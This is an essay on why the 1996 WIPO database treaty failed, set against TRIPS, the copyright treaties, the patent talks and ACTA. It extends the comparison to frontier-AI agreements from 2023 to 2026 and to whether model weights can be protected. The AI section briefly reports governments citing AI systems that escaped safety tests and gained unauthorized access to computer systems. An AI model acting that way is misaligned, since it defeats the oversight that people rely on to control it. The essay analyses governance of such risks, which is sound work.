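The United States made almost two thirds of the world's databases in the 1990s, so a treaty without it would have left out most of the industry. In *The Legal Protection of Databases*, Davison (2003) wrote that Congress's failure to pass a law had "no doubt hampered" the work at WIPO, and expected the push for a treaty to intensify once Congress acted. Congress's inaction better explains why no treaty followed after 1997 than why the 1996 conference didn't adopt one. The US government was a sponsor of the treaty in 1996, but nineteen delegations wanted to postpone it or do without it.

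American producers also needed a new law less than they claimed. *Database Protection in the United States is Alive and Well* (Leaffer 2016), a reply to Davison from a 2006 symposium, lists protections they already had. Courts enforced licence terms that forbade copying. A federal court in California ordered a company to stop sending about 100,000 automated queries a day to eBay's auction site, on the theory that they trespassed on eBay's property. Copyright also turned out to cover more than producers had feared after *Feist*. An appeals court protected a guide to used car values because the figures reflected the editors' judgment. On that reasoning, the Ohio publisher in the earlier examples might have copyright in its own estimates of what a tractor is worth, though not in the prices that tractors fetched at auction. Leaffer thinks the last bills in Congress failed because they satisfied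 nobody. Producers who could already sue many copyists had little reason to accept a weak law.

The same substitutes weakened the reciprocity condition. Its critics usually blame the subsidiary route, which let the largest American firms obtain the European right without persuading Congress to pass an equivalent law. Bitton found no data on how many foreign companies used this route. Few moved to Europe, perhaps because the big firms already had offices there or because the right was worth too little to move for. Either way, exclusion did them little harm. Davison also doubted the condition on legal grounds, arguing that the database right overlaps so much with copyright that existing treaties may oblige the EU to give it to foreigners anyway. In 1998, the US Patent and Trademark Office had read TRIPS as imposing no such obligation.

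Scientists made the strongest complaint about evidence. ICSU/CODATA objected that neither the EU nor WIPO had commissioned an impartial study of whether existing law was inadequate. That helps explain why so many governments asked for more research. But the European Commission published its disappointing results only after the WIPO talks had lapsed, so those results cannot have ended the talks.

The research WIPO commissioned gave poorer countries little reason to agree. Riis (2002), in *Economic Impact of the Protection of Unoriginal Databases in Developing Countries*, reasoned that countries which import most of their information would immediately pay more royalties to foreign owners, while any gain from new local databases would come later. That gain was plausible for printed directories, but online databases required computers and networks that most of these countries lacked. Supporters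 of strong patents could promise that foreign firms would bring technology with them, but a database contains no new technology to transfer. Riis did not firmly conclude that protection would harm the least developed countries, but had "grave doubts" about its benefits for them and advised against the strongest form.

Other fears overstated the reach of the European right. Rungrojtanakul (2005), in *Legal Protection of Sui Generis Databases*, imagined a Swiss company that compiles data on traditional Chinese medicines and then stops Chinese researchers from sharing it. The right would let the company stop them from copying its collection, but not from gathering the same knowledge from the original sources.

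The expected costs gave these governments a reason to refuse the treaty, but many of them had just accepted TRIPS, which also raised their royalty payments. Costs therefore do not explain why they were free to refuse this time.

The crowded conference is the weakest explanation for why the database right stayed regional. The Congressional Research Service (1998) attributed the postponement to too little time in Geneva and too little preparation beforehand, but WIPO then had nine years to make up for both.

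### TRIPS and the copyright treaties

In the 1980s the United States, the European Community and Japan wanted stronger intellectual property protection abroad than they were likely to get at WIPO, where a government that disliked a treaty could stay out of it. So they took the subject to the world trade talks that began in 1986. India and Brazil led the resistance because their industries relied on weaker patent rules, especially for medicines.

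TRIPS passed because it was part of a package. Governments that wanted the secure access to foreign markets that came with joining the new World Trade Organization had to accept the intellectual property rules too. If a member broke them, another member could bring a complaint and, if it won, eventually withdraw trade benefits. Poorer countries got extra years to comply.

There was little economic evidence that stronger intellectual property protection would benefit those countries. Riis reports that surveys had found no significant link between protection and foreign investment. In the 1960s and 1970s African countries had stronger laws on paper than South Korea, yet foreign firms licensed far more technology to South Korea. Riis cautions that foreign owners may have had trouble enforcing their rights in Africa, so the comparison proves little about the effect of enforceable laws. It still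 suggests that governments accepted TRIPS more for the trade benefits than for its effect on innovation.

The 1996 copyright treaties had no such package behind them. The United States wanted rules for copying and distributing works online. According to the Association of Research Libraries (2001), it released its domestic plan in Washington and Geneva at the same time, as a model for other countries. The EU and Japan also wanted the treaties.

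The WIPO Copyright Treaty and the WIPO Performances and Phonograms Treaty were easier to accept than the database treaty because they built on rights that most members already had. Lehman told The New York Times (1996) that the copyright treaty would create international recognition of "rights already in U.S. law". Countries could also keep their own legal methods. The United States could go on protecting sound recordings through copyright, although much of the world uses a separate right. The copyright treaty took effect in March 2002, after thirty ratifications, and had 119 members by August 2026. Trade pressure came later, when US trade agreements required partners such as Singapore to join.

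Article 5 of the copyright treaty protects the selection or arrangement of a database's contents and leaves the data themselves unprotected, as TRIPS does and as the Supreme Court did in *Feist*. The conference that set aside the European right therefore adopted a common standard for databases, at the level of protection that European and American copyright law already shared.

### The patent treaty

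A patent applicant who wants protection in thirty countries has to satisfy thirty laws. Patent offices apply somewhat different tests and repeat one another's searches. According to WIPO's *Draft Substantive Patent Law Treaty*, its patent committee decided in November 2000 to draft a treaty that would make the tests the same. The committee had a first draft in May 2001.

The draft then expanded to cover which inventions a country must allow people to patent and on what grounds it may refuse, questions that TRIPS had partly left to each government. Developing countries feared losing that freedom. Some delegations also wanted applicants to disclose the origin of any genetic resources or traditional knowledge they had used.

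In 2004 the United States, Japan and the European Patent Office tried to save the project by cutting it to four topics. These were prior art (what the public already knew before the application), novelty, inventive step (whether the invention would have been obvious to a specialist) and the grace period in which inventors may publish before they apply. Developing countries wanted nine more, including technology transfer and anticompetitive practices, but the United States and Japan insisted on only four. According to Intellectual Property Watch's *WIPO Patent Harmonisation Effort Stalls Until September Assembly* (2006), developing countries were willing to negotiate all thirteen together, as long as the topics had equal standing.

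In April 2006 WIPO's members gave up on agreeing even a work program for patent harmonization. The chairman, Ron Marchant of the UK Patent Office, concluded that "it is not yet the time," according to WIPO's *Patent Law Harmonization* (2006). Developing countries had proposed an exchange much like the one behind TRIPS, asking for action on their own subjects in return for the treaty, and the countries that wanted the treaty refused. Some officials saw the breakdown as a loss for developing countries too, because the patent talks had given them leverage to seek reform of WIPO, Law Wire (2006) reported. The United States said it would pursue harmonization in other forums.

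Until 2013 the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent something, while nearly every other country gave it to the first to apply. This also weakened the American position, because a complete treaty would probably have required Congress to change the American rule, which small inventors defended.

### The anti-counterfeiting agreement

Supporters of the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) left out the countries likely to object and negotiated stronger enforcement rules among themselves. Manufacturing Chemist's *European Parliament rejects ACTA* (2012) lists the participants as the EU and its members, the United States, Japan, Australia, Canada, Mexico, Morocco, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea and Switzerland. China, India and Brazil did not take part.

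ACTA's supporters hoped other countries would adopt its standards. Associated Press' *EU Parliament rejects ACTA anti-piracy treaty* (2012) reported that EU officials expected no change to European law and saw the agreement as a way of exporting it. That was meant to reassure Europeans, but it also gave them no visible benefit to weigh against their fears about internet surveillance and censorship.

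Since 2009, most EU trade agreements have needed the consent of the European Parliament, which can approve or reject them but not amend them. Five of its committees advised against the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA), and more than two million people signed a petition against it (Jasserand, *European Parliament*, 2012). David Martin, the member responsible for the file, had called the text too vague and open to misinterpretation, the European Parliament reported. On July 4, 2012, the Parliament rejected ACTA by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions. No EU country could then join by itself (Scoop, *European Parliament Rejects ACTA*, 2012). ACTA needed six ratifications to take effect, and only Japan ratified it.

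Avoiding opponents abroad had not removed opposition at home. The EU had been one of the main promoters of the agreement, as it had been of the database treaty.

### Five questions

The database record and these comparisons suggest five questions to ask of any proposed agreement:

1. Does the leading producer country gain?
2. Can its domestic law and politics deliver?
3. Is exclusion costly and hard to avoid?
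4. Is there evidence the rule works?
5. Is it tied to something else states want?

The first two questions need separate answers because a government can want an agreement that its legislature will not carry out, as happened with databases in the United States. Where two large producers promote an agreement together, both have to carry it out. The question about exclusion comes from the reciprocity condition, and the one about ties comes from TRIPS, where poorer countries accepted costs in return for trade. No question covers conference time because every negotiation that lacked support failed despite having years to continue.

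| Rule or agreement | Leader gains? | Leader can deliver? | Exclusion costly? | Evidence it works? | Tied to something else? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chip law, 1984 | Yes | Yes | Yes, for chip exporters | No | No | Most chip-making countries copied it |
| Chip treaty, 1989 | No | No | No | No | No | Never took effect |
| TRIPS, 1994 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weak for poorer countries | Yes, trade | Binds WTO members |
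| Database right and draft treaty, 1996 | Producers yes, users no | No | Little | No | Only in EU agreements | Stayed regional |
| Copyright treaties, 1996 | Yes | Yes | Little | Not shown | Only later | Widely adopted |
| Patent treaty, 2000–2006 | Yes | Uncertain | No | Only expected savings | No | Halted |
| ACTA, 2012 | Yes | Not in the EU | No | Not shown | No | Never took effect |

The answer to both of the first two questions is yes for all three rules that spread widely. A gain for the leading producer was not enough to make a rule spread, since the patent treaty and ACTA also offered one and did not spread widely.

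Evidence matters for whether a rule is worth having, but it did little to determine which of these rules spread. Governments copied the chip law before anyone knew whether it helped, and they signed TRIPS on weak evidence.

The copyright treaties fit the questions worst, because they attracted members for years even though countries lost little by staying out and the treaties had no tie to trade. They required less of most governments than the database treaty would have. How far a rule departs from existing law probably matters separately, and the question about domestic delivery only partly covers this.

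The database right itself provides the best evidence that ties matter. Davison describes how the EU, after meeting resistance at WIPO, turned to its agreements with individual countries, including those that wanted to become members. The right was much the same and the evidence for it was no better, but this time governments accepted it. Some of these countries might have adopted it even without those ties. Many were leaving central planning, and Riis thought such countries were better placed to benefit than developing ones because they had more educated workers and larger scientific sectors.

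### Why reciprocity worked for chips

Both the American chip law and the European Directive protected foreigners if their home country had a similar law, and both had a way around this condition. A Japanese chipmaker could get American protection without a Japanese law by selling each new layout in the United States first, but this meant delaying sales at home every time. An American database publisher could get European protection through a European subsidiary, which was a one-time expense that many large publishers had already paid.

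Another difference was that the chip offer came from the largest producer and went to countries that were trying to catch up and sold heavily in its market. The EU made its database offer to the United States, which was well ahead. American producers had a huge home market and did not depend on Europe.

Domestic opposition differed even more. Chipmakers were also the main copiers of chips, and the law let them study a rival's layout for their own designs, so a Japanese chipmaker could support the law both as an owner and as a competitor. Large groups of database users, such as librarians and scientists, would never own a database worth protecting, and in the United States these groups knew how to lobby. American supporters of a database right also had to deal with *Feist*, while chip laws faced no such court decision.

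The chip law also offered interim protection, and the Directive did not. It is hard to say how much this mattered, because the other differences between the two laws also made the chip law more likely to spread. An interim offer might have persuaded some countries to adopt a database right, but it would hardly have persuaded Congress, since the American firms best able to lobby could already get the European right through subsidiaries.

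### What seven cases can prove

The table has only seven rows, but five yes-or-no questions allow thirty-two combinations of answers, so several theories would fit it equally well. The simplest, which needs only two questions, is that an agreement spreads if it requires little change or offers a lot in return.

The seven cases are also not independent, because the United States promoted or opposed all of them and TRIPS incorporated most of the chip treaty's text. All of them concern intellectual property, and all reached at least a draft, so proposals that failed before then are missing.

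Hindsight is probably the biggest problem. Anyone who knows that TRIPS succeeded can easily see exclusion from the World Trade Organization as harmful, but this would have been less obvious in 1986, before the organization existed. Some entries are also open to dispute. If later trade agreements count, the copyright treaties were tied to trade and are no longer an exception. The five questions can help identify where to look in a new negotiation, but they cannot give the odds of success.

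### Was the failure a good thing?

The table counts any rule that spread as a success, even though bad rules can spread. Davison concludes that the Directive was a mistake because it created a new property right with real costs and no demonstrated benefit, and that the United States and WIPO did well to avoid repeating it despite considerable pressure. In the 2003 book, Davison had accepted a case for some limited protection of investment in databases but objected to a strong, uniform right over every kind of information. Leaffer, who ended with "Three cheers for legislative gridlock," agreed that the costs outweighed the benefits.

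A treaty would have made the mistake harder to correct. The EU can still narrow or repeal its right by itself, whereas a treaty member would first have to renegotiate or withdraw. In 2004 the European Court of Justice narrowed the right by using the investment in a part of a database to decide whether that part was substantial. The draft treaty used the part's value instead. If that text had bound the EU, the Court would have had much less room to rule as it did.

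Because countries disagreed, researchers could also compare Europe with countries that did not have the right. If the treaty had spread the right everywhere in 1996, the Commission's belief that protection raises investment would have been much harder to check.

It is less certain how much harm the failure prevented. In 2018 the Commission found little sign that the right had damaged competition in Europe. The harm might have been greater elsewhere. Riis warned that universities in poorer countries were especially exposed to high prices for research databases.

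The main reply is that differences between national laws also cost money. According to the Directive's recitals, such differences had "direct negative effects" on trade within Europe. Supporters of the patent treaty argued at WIPO that differences in patent law made offices duplicate work and kept individual inventors and small firms from benefiting fully from their inventions. For databases, too, the burden falls mostly on small firms, which are least able to pay for a European subsidiary. A scientist who combines data from several countries has to find out which collections are protected and where.

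A common text does not remove all of these costs. Bitton cites a study for the European Commission that found only Italy and Spain had followed the Directive very closely. Denmark, Finland and Sweden let lawful users take a whole catalogue and left out the rule that renews protection after substantial new investment. The Commission still concluded in 2005 that the Directive had largely achieved its aim of harmonization.

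Governments can also reduce the costs without agreeing on the law. In July 2006, three months after the patent talks stopped, the American and Japanese patent offices began a trial that let applicants get a faster examination at one office if the other had already approved their claims.

The problems caused by differing laws are an argument for having one rule, but not for any particular rule. Davison points out that the EU could have harmonized downward by ending the British and Irish protection for plain lists and adding nothing in its place. If Britain and the EU had done that, the Leeds and Paris publishers would now face the same law on both sides of the Channel, though neither could use a database right to stop a competitor from copying its prices.

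## 2023 to 2026: International agreements on frontier AI, and whether the database record applies to them

Between November 2023 and November 2026, governments issued a series of declarations on frontier AI, almost none of them legally binding. The only treaty from those years is mainly about human rights. The United States and China, home to the leading developers, signed some of the declarations but did not join the two that placed the most demands on developers.

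### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023. Shortly beforehand, *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023), a comment from the London think tank Chatham House, predicted that the meeting would not deliver a regulatory framework but could be an important first step. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration along with the EU. They agreed that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, and they agreed to keep meeting. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading companies on testing new models before release.

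At the next summit, in Seoul on May 21 and 22, 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were American and one, Zhipu AI, was Chinese. Each promised to publish the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Nobody outside the companies could enforce these promises. The United States signed the ministers' statement, but China, which took part in the ministers' session, did not.

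The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its treaty, the Framework Convention on AI, for signature on September 5, 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed that day. China had no part in the negotiations. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three from Council members, and then binds the states that have ratified it. It does little for frontier safety, because it leaves out national security and lets each state decide whether to apply its obligations directly to private companies.

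At a summit in Paris on February 10 and 11, 2025, about sixty governments endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. China signed it, but the United States and Britain refused. US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry. The British government, by contrast, objected that the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not adequately address national security. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, judged that the appetite for significant regulation appeared to have waned.

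The United States, China and more than eighty other governments endorsed the voluntary declaration of the following summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House official who led the American delegation, said there that the United States rejected global governance of AI.

### The autumn of 2026

The United States and China appear to have moved further apart over the next few months, judging by the title of a Brookings briefing for a July policy dialogue, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Other governments then began to ask for more than they had asked for at the summits.

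On September 22 the Dutch government published a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, signed by leaders and ministers of 21 countries and by the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists Norway, Finland, Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands and Singapore among the signatories. The signatories cited AI systems that had escaped safety tests and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. They wanted companies to test every frontier model before release and let qualified outside experts assess it. Governments would coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. The signatories also asked UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities crossed agreed thresholds. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan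 and India did not sign.

France, Japan and Britain did sign a second text seven weeks later. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists signatures on November 9 by the heads of state and government of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine companies also signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Google, Meta, every Chinese developer and both of the leading governments were absent.

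The Paris Declaration is more detailed than the earlier ones. Its signatories will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format so that others can compare them. Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to be able to shut a model down, including during training and internal use. Policymakers commit to give whistleblowers confidential channels. The signatories went less far on incident reporting, agreeing to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The declaration has no deadlines or penalties, and developers accept outside evaluation only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which lets a company argue that it already does enough.

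Britain wants to take this further at the G20, the group of large economies that it will chair in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker", citing its ties with the EU, the United States and China and the expertise of its AI Security Institute (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). On November 30 he warned that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months" (CNA, *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). The proposed agreement, the Manchester Compact, would call for people to be able to intervene in AI systems, for incident reporting and for independent safety checks (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026). Leaders could adopt it at the G20 summit, which will take place on November 27 and 28, 2027 (Cabinet Office, *Manchester to host world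 leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit*, 2026).

| Date | Text | Who agreed | Legal force | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | None | Signed | Signed |
| May 2024 | Seoul company commitments | 16 companies at first | None | Nine companies | One company |
| Sep 2024 | Council of Europe convention | Open to members and others | Binds states that ratify | Signed | Outside |
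| Feb 2025 | Paris summit statement | About 60 governments | None | Refused | Signed |
| Feb 2026 | New Delhi declaration | More than 80 governments | None | Signed | Signed |
| Sep 2026 | Call for Control | 21 countries and the European Commission | None | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| Nov 2026 | Paris Declaration | Nine countries and nine companies | None | Four companies only | Did not sign |
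| Nov 2027 | Manchester Compact | Planned for the G20 | Not settled | Opposes global rules | Wants coordination |

### What Washington and Beijing want

President Trump rejects the idea of global rules (Stan, *'Rise to this moment'*, 2026), mainly because they might cost the United States its lead. He has also called warnings that AI threatens human existence a "HOAX". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed at the White House in September on a system for alerting each other to AI incidents, but that Trump was reluctant to add guardrails. In the same week, Burnham took the G20 plan to the UN General Assembly, along with a British-American partnership on AI in defence. Trump repeated his objection to global rules on November 19 at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, where Xi urged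 the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Chinese officials and researchers generally favor global rules made at the United Nations. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025), writing with contributors from Alibaba, Tencent and many Chinese research institutes, argue for a UN-centred system in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*. They reason that AI's risks cross borders, so no country can escape them or contain the technology through its own regulation alone. They also criticize export controls, such as the American limits on selling advanced AI chips to China, for leaving less room for cooperation.

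This makes China's absence from the Call for Control harder to explain than the United States' absence, because the signatories wanted UN members to act. One plausible reason is that China had already proposed its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Another is that it was about to hold direct talks with Washington as an equal.

Those talks have produced more than any of the larger meetings that both countries attended. In September the White House announced a regular dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither side had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what they would have to tell each other. According to the Chinese account of the same meeting, which Stan (2026) describes in *‘Always under human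 control’*, the two countries would jointly prevent the misuse of AI. On November 10 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had also agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained. The two presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

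### How a safety rule differs from a property right

A database right gives its holder something to sell. A rule requiring developers to test their models makes them spend time and money, and much of the benefit goes to other people, some of them abroad. A company might lobby for a database right at home in order to gain one in Europe, but it has no similar reason to lobby for a testing rule. A government can still exclude untested models from its market, but that withholds access to customers rather than a legal right.

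Countries could still agree to test despite the cost. Suppose that two countries have one developer each, that testing costs a country 10 units, and that an untested model is expected to do 8 units of damage in each country. A country that tests alone spends 10 units to spare itself 8, so it has no reason to test. If both test, each spends 10 units and avoids 16, for a net gain of 6. But each would gain 8 if the other tested and it did not, so the agreement needs some way to catch cheating.

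The problem disappears if the amount of damage changes. If an untested model did 12 units of damage at home, a government would require tests whatever its rival did. If it did only 3 units in each country, testing both models would prevent 6 units of damage in each country, but each would lose 10 units by testing, so refusing would be sensible. Evidence about the size of the danger therefore matters more here than it did for chips or patents, where exporters wanted the rule regardless. A president who believes that the gravest warnings are a hoax is in effect assuming the lower damage figure.

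Database law and AI agreements also differ in what happens to a country that stays out. A country without a database law gave up protection for its databases in Europe but kept access to cheap copies. A country that stays out of an AI agreement can still be hit by a cyberattack from a model that escaped from a test in another country. This gives outsiders a reason to want other countries' developers under control, but little reason to accept the burdens of an agreement themselves.

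The small number of frontier AI developers makes an agreement easier to start. Thousands of firms made databases, while an agreement on frontier models could start with perhaps a dozen companies in two countries. But this concentration also gives those two countries a veto, much as the 1989 chip treaty could achieve nothing without the United States and Japan.

Compliance is harder to check for AI rules than for database law. The tractor company can find its own prices on a competitor's website, but a developer that skips a dangerous-capability test, or runs one and doesn't disclose the result, leaves no public evidence. Private owners also enforced database law by going to court, whereas no one owns a right that an untested model infringes. Inspectors would need access to companies' internal work, including unreleased models.

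The EU took almost eight years to go from a consultation paper to the Directive, and the world trade talks took as long to produce TRIPS. At that speed, an agreement that fixed particular tests for frontier models would be out of date long before it took effect. The signatories of the Paris Declaration want evaluation methods that "keep pace" with the models, so a treaty would have to let a technical body change the methods without a new ratification.

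### Security treaties as a model

If the danger crosses borders and two rival powers hold most of the technology, arms control looks like a better precedent than intellectual property. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear arsenals without a trade package, because each feared the other's weapons. Some agreements on nuclear risk came quickly. The two countries agreed on a hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. After the reactor explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986, states negotiated a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents that took effect the same October.

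The American-Chinese alert channel is a modest arrangement of the same kind, and the two governments didn't need their legislatures to create it. The two sides also plan to work on "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Strategic stability is a term from nuclear arms control, though Xi applied it to the whole relationship. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) that a crisis could lead governments to the global coordination they now resist, and that governments should prepare for one.

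Arms control had advantages that AI lacks, however. The governments owned the weapons and could count the other side's missile silos from satellites. Private companies own frontier models, so a president who promised to limit them would need those companies' consent or an act of Congress. Foreign instruments can detect a radiation leak that a country does not report, as Swedish ones did after Chernobyl, but an incident inside an AI company may leave no trace outside it. Arms control did worse where weapons were easy to hide. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons program for years after joining.

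Some security treaties also resemble TRIPS in that countries got something else they wanted in return for agreeing. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries that gave up nuclear weapons were promised help with civilian nuclear technology, and many were also under American or Soviet protection. The record of security treaties is the better guide for alert channels and military uses of AI, which governments control directly, but it is a weaker guide to rules about how a company tests a commercial product.

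### A treaty that waits for evidence

A conditional safety treaty would impose few obligations until the danger became clearer. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch advocacy group, has proposed one in which government safety institutes would audit the largest training projects, and member states would have to halt any whose risk the institutes judged unacceptable. The Call for Control contains a milder version, which would require states only to meet once an agreed capability threshold was crossed.

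Such a treaty is attractive because governments need not agree now about how dangerous AI is. If a skeptical government is right, models never reach the threshold and the government gives up very little. In the example above, the countries would agree to start testing if the expected damage from a model rose from 3 to 8. The treaty could also take effect only when both the United States and China had joined, so that neither slowed down alone, which Trump says he wants to avoid.

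The Montreal Protocol of 1987, on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is an encouraging precedent. It took effect only after at least eleven states accounting for two thirds of consumption had ratified it, and its members can tighten limits on chemicals it already covers without ratifying a new treaty. The nuclear test ban treaty of 1996 is a discouraging one. It is still not in force because it needs ratification by 44 named states, and the United States and China are among those that have signed but not ratified it.

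Timing is the bigger difficulty. Governments would have to keep the promise just when one country's developers had built something extremely powerful, which is when that country's government would least want to stop. Its rivals would also have to trust the measurement. Institutes can judge whether a model has crossed a threshold only if they already have access to unreleased models and have agreed on the tests. The treaty would therefore have to establish inspectors and testing methods without waiting for evidence, and developers and governments would find that intrusive from the first day.

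### Many smaller arrangements

Other governments could proceed without Washington and Beijing. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) finds that middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and urges Britain to help them. Small groups can change their rules quickly, and a failed experiment in one group does not bind other countries. The network of government testing bodies, which the Paris signatories want to use, already lets technical staff work together while their leaders disagree. Patent offices likewise kept cooperating after WIPO's patent talks collapsed.

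Smaller groups can also deal with companies directly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Declaration although the United States did not. AI developers can decide to test their models at any time, but a similar arrangement was not possible with databases because a publisher's promise could not give anyone else a legal right.

The weakness of small-group agreements is that the countries and companies that sign are mostly those already inclined to be careful. The nine companies in Paris did not include several of the largest developers. A company can also drop a voluntary promise when a competitor pulls ahead. ACTA, too, started with willing countries, and its standards did not spread. Small groups are good at working out shared tests and reporting formats, but to bind a developer that refuses, they need leverage over it, which for most middle powers means access to their customers.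 The signatories have already split into overlapping groups. Germany signed the Call for Control but not the Paris Declaration, while Britain did the reverse.

### What still looks like Geneva

The database record still fits how governments have behaved so far. In the earlier comparison of seven agreements, rules seemed to spread if they required little change or offered a lot in return. The Bletchley and New Delhi declarations required almost nothing, and both powers signed them. The Call for Control proposed mandatory testing and possibly an international body to verify it, but offered nothing in exchange, and neither power joined it. As with databases, many governments accept that there is a problem, but the country that leads the industry sees no gain in a common rule.

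The database record is an imperfect guide to AI agreements. The statement that the United States refused to sign in Paris in 2025 also required almost nothing, so the change of administration in Washington probably mattered more than the text. In 1996 the American government wanted a database treaty and failed to get it partly because of opposition at home, whereas the reluctance on AI begins in the White House. A new president could therefore change the American position on AI faster than a new head of the patent office could have changed Congress's mind about databases. Most agreements in the earlier comparison were also about who would earn money from a product, so they are weak evidence of how governments behave when they are frightened. The alert channel shows that even this White House will accept an arrangement that reduces a shared danger without weakening its lead.

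Britain's planned Manchester Compact is the next test of international agreement on frontier AI. The G20 works by consensus, so the United States and China can each block it. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, sees Britain's G20 presidency as a chance to lead on guardrails against loss of control but adds that Britain needs both countries on board. A Politico report, summarized in Greek in Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable.

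The British government has also decided to seek this agreement before it introduces dedicated domestic AI legislation, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). In 1996 the American delegation likewise took a database text to Geneva that Congress had not examined. British governments usually control Parliament, so Burnham is less likely to have his position rejected at home. The decision is more likely to hurt the negotiation, because Britain will be asking other countries to require independent safety checks of frontier developers before its own law does.

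## Agreements on model weights

Model weights, like databases in 1996, are expensive to produce and cost almost nothing to copy. An agreement on weights would therefore resemble the proposed database treaty more closely than an agreement on testing would. Negotiators would have to start from copyright, trade secret and database laws, which are poorly suited to weights.

### Copyright and trade secrets

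A trained model usually comes as a small file of code that runs it and a much larger file of weights. Copyright covers the code like other software, but Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?* describes obstacles to copyright in the weights. A computer adjusts their values automatically during training, so no programmer picks them. Each value is also functional, and EU copyright does not protect expression that a technical function dictates. Developers usually cannot predict or explain the values, which makes it hard to call anyone their author, though a developer could argue that it controlled the training as a whole and that compiled software also consists of numbers.

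Copyright protection for model weights is also doubtful in American law. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) gives the same two reasons, and Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, adds that bare numbers are unlikely to qualify for a patent. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) raises a further problem. If the weights are a compressed copy of the training data, the copyright claim to them may belong to the people who created that data rather than to the developers.

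Trade secret law suits unpublished weights much better. It protects information that is valuable because it is secret, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a developer who publishes its weights loses the protection. Written Description's *Common questions on AI and trade secrecy* (2025) says that weights may be protectable and that AI companies already treat them as secrets. Trade secret law is also more harmonized than database law ever was, because TRIPS requires every member of the World Trade Organization, including the United States and China, to protect undisclosed business information. A Californian developer whose stolen weights turned up at a company in Shanghai would have a claim there, though proving the theft could be difficult.

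### Is a weights file a database?

Suppose the Paris publisher from the earlier examples trains a model on its tractor prices to estimate the price of a used tractor. The price file is a database. The model's weights file is also a database only if its contents are independent of one another, systematically arranged and individually accessible.

Model weights easily meet the requirement that items in a database be individually accessible, because the file stores them in labelled tables and a program can look up any of them by position. The requirement that items be independent is harder to meet, because the European Court of Justice asks whether they keep their value when separated. A farmer can learn something from a single auction price, but a single weight, such as 0.0137, means nothing on its own.

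The case for protection relies on *Verlag Esterbauer*, a 2015 ruling in which the Court treated a topographical map as a database. The Court judged the value of the extracted material from the viewpoint of anyone interested in it, and Wolters Kluwer reasons that many people are interested in weights. But they nearly always want the whole file or a large connected block of it. A publisher of cycling maps could use the extracted map data, but scattered weights would not be useful in the same way.

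The requirement of substantial investment is a bigger obstacle. Since the 2004 rulings on sports data, spending on creating a database's contents has not counted, and training seems to create the weights. It is hard to argue that training merely collects numbers that already existed, because the horses' names also existed before the British Horseracing Board put them in a list of runners, and the Court still treated the list as something the Board had created. A better argument, which Wolters Kluwer takes from the law professor Matthias Leistner, is that structuring raw data is a way of presenting it, and spending on presentation does count. But the Court has tied presentation to arranging a database's contents and making each item accessible, and nobody can look up a particular auction in the publisher's model.

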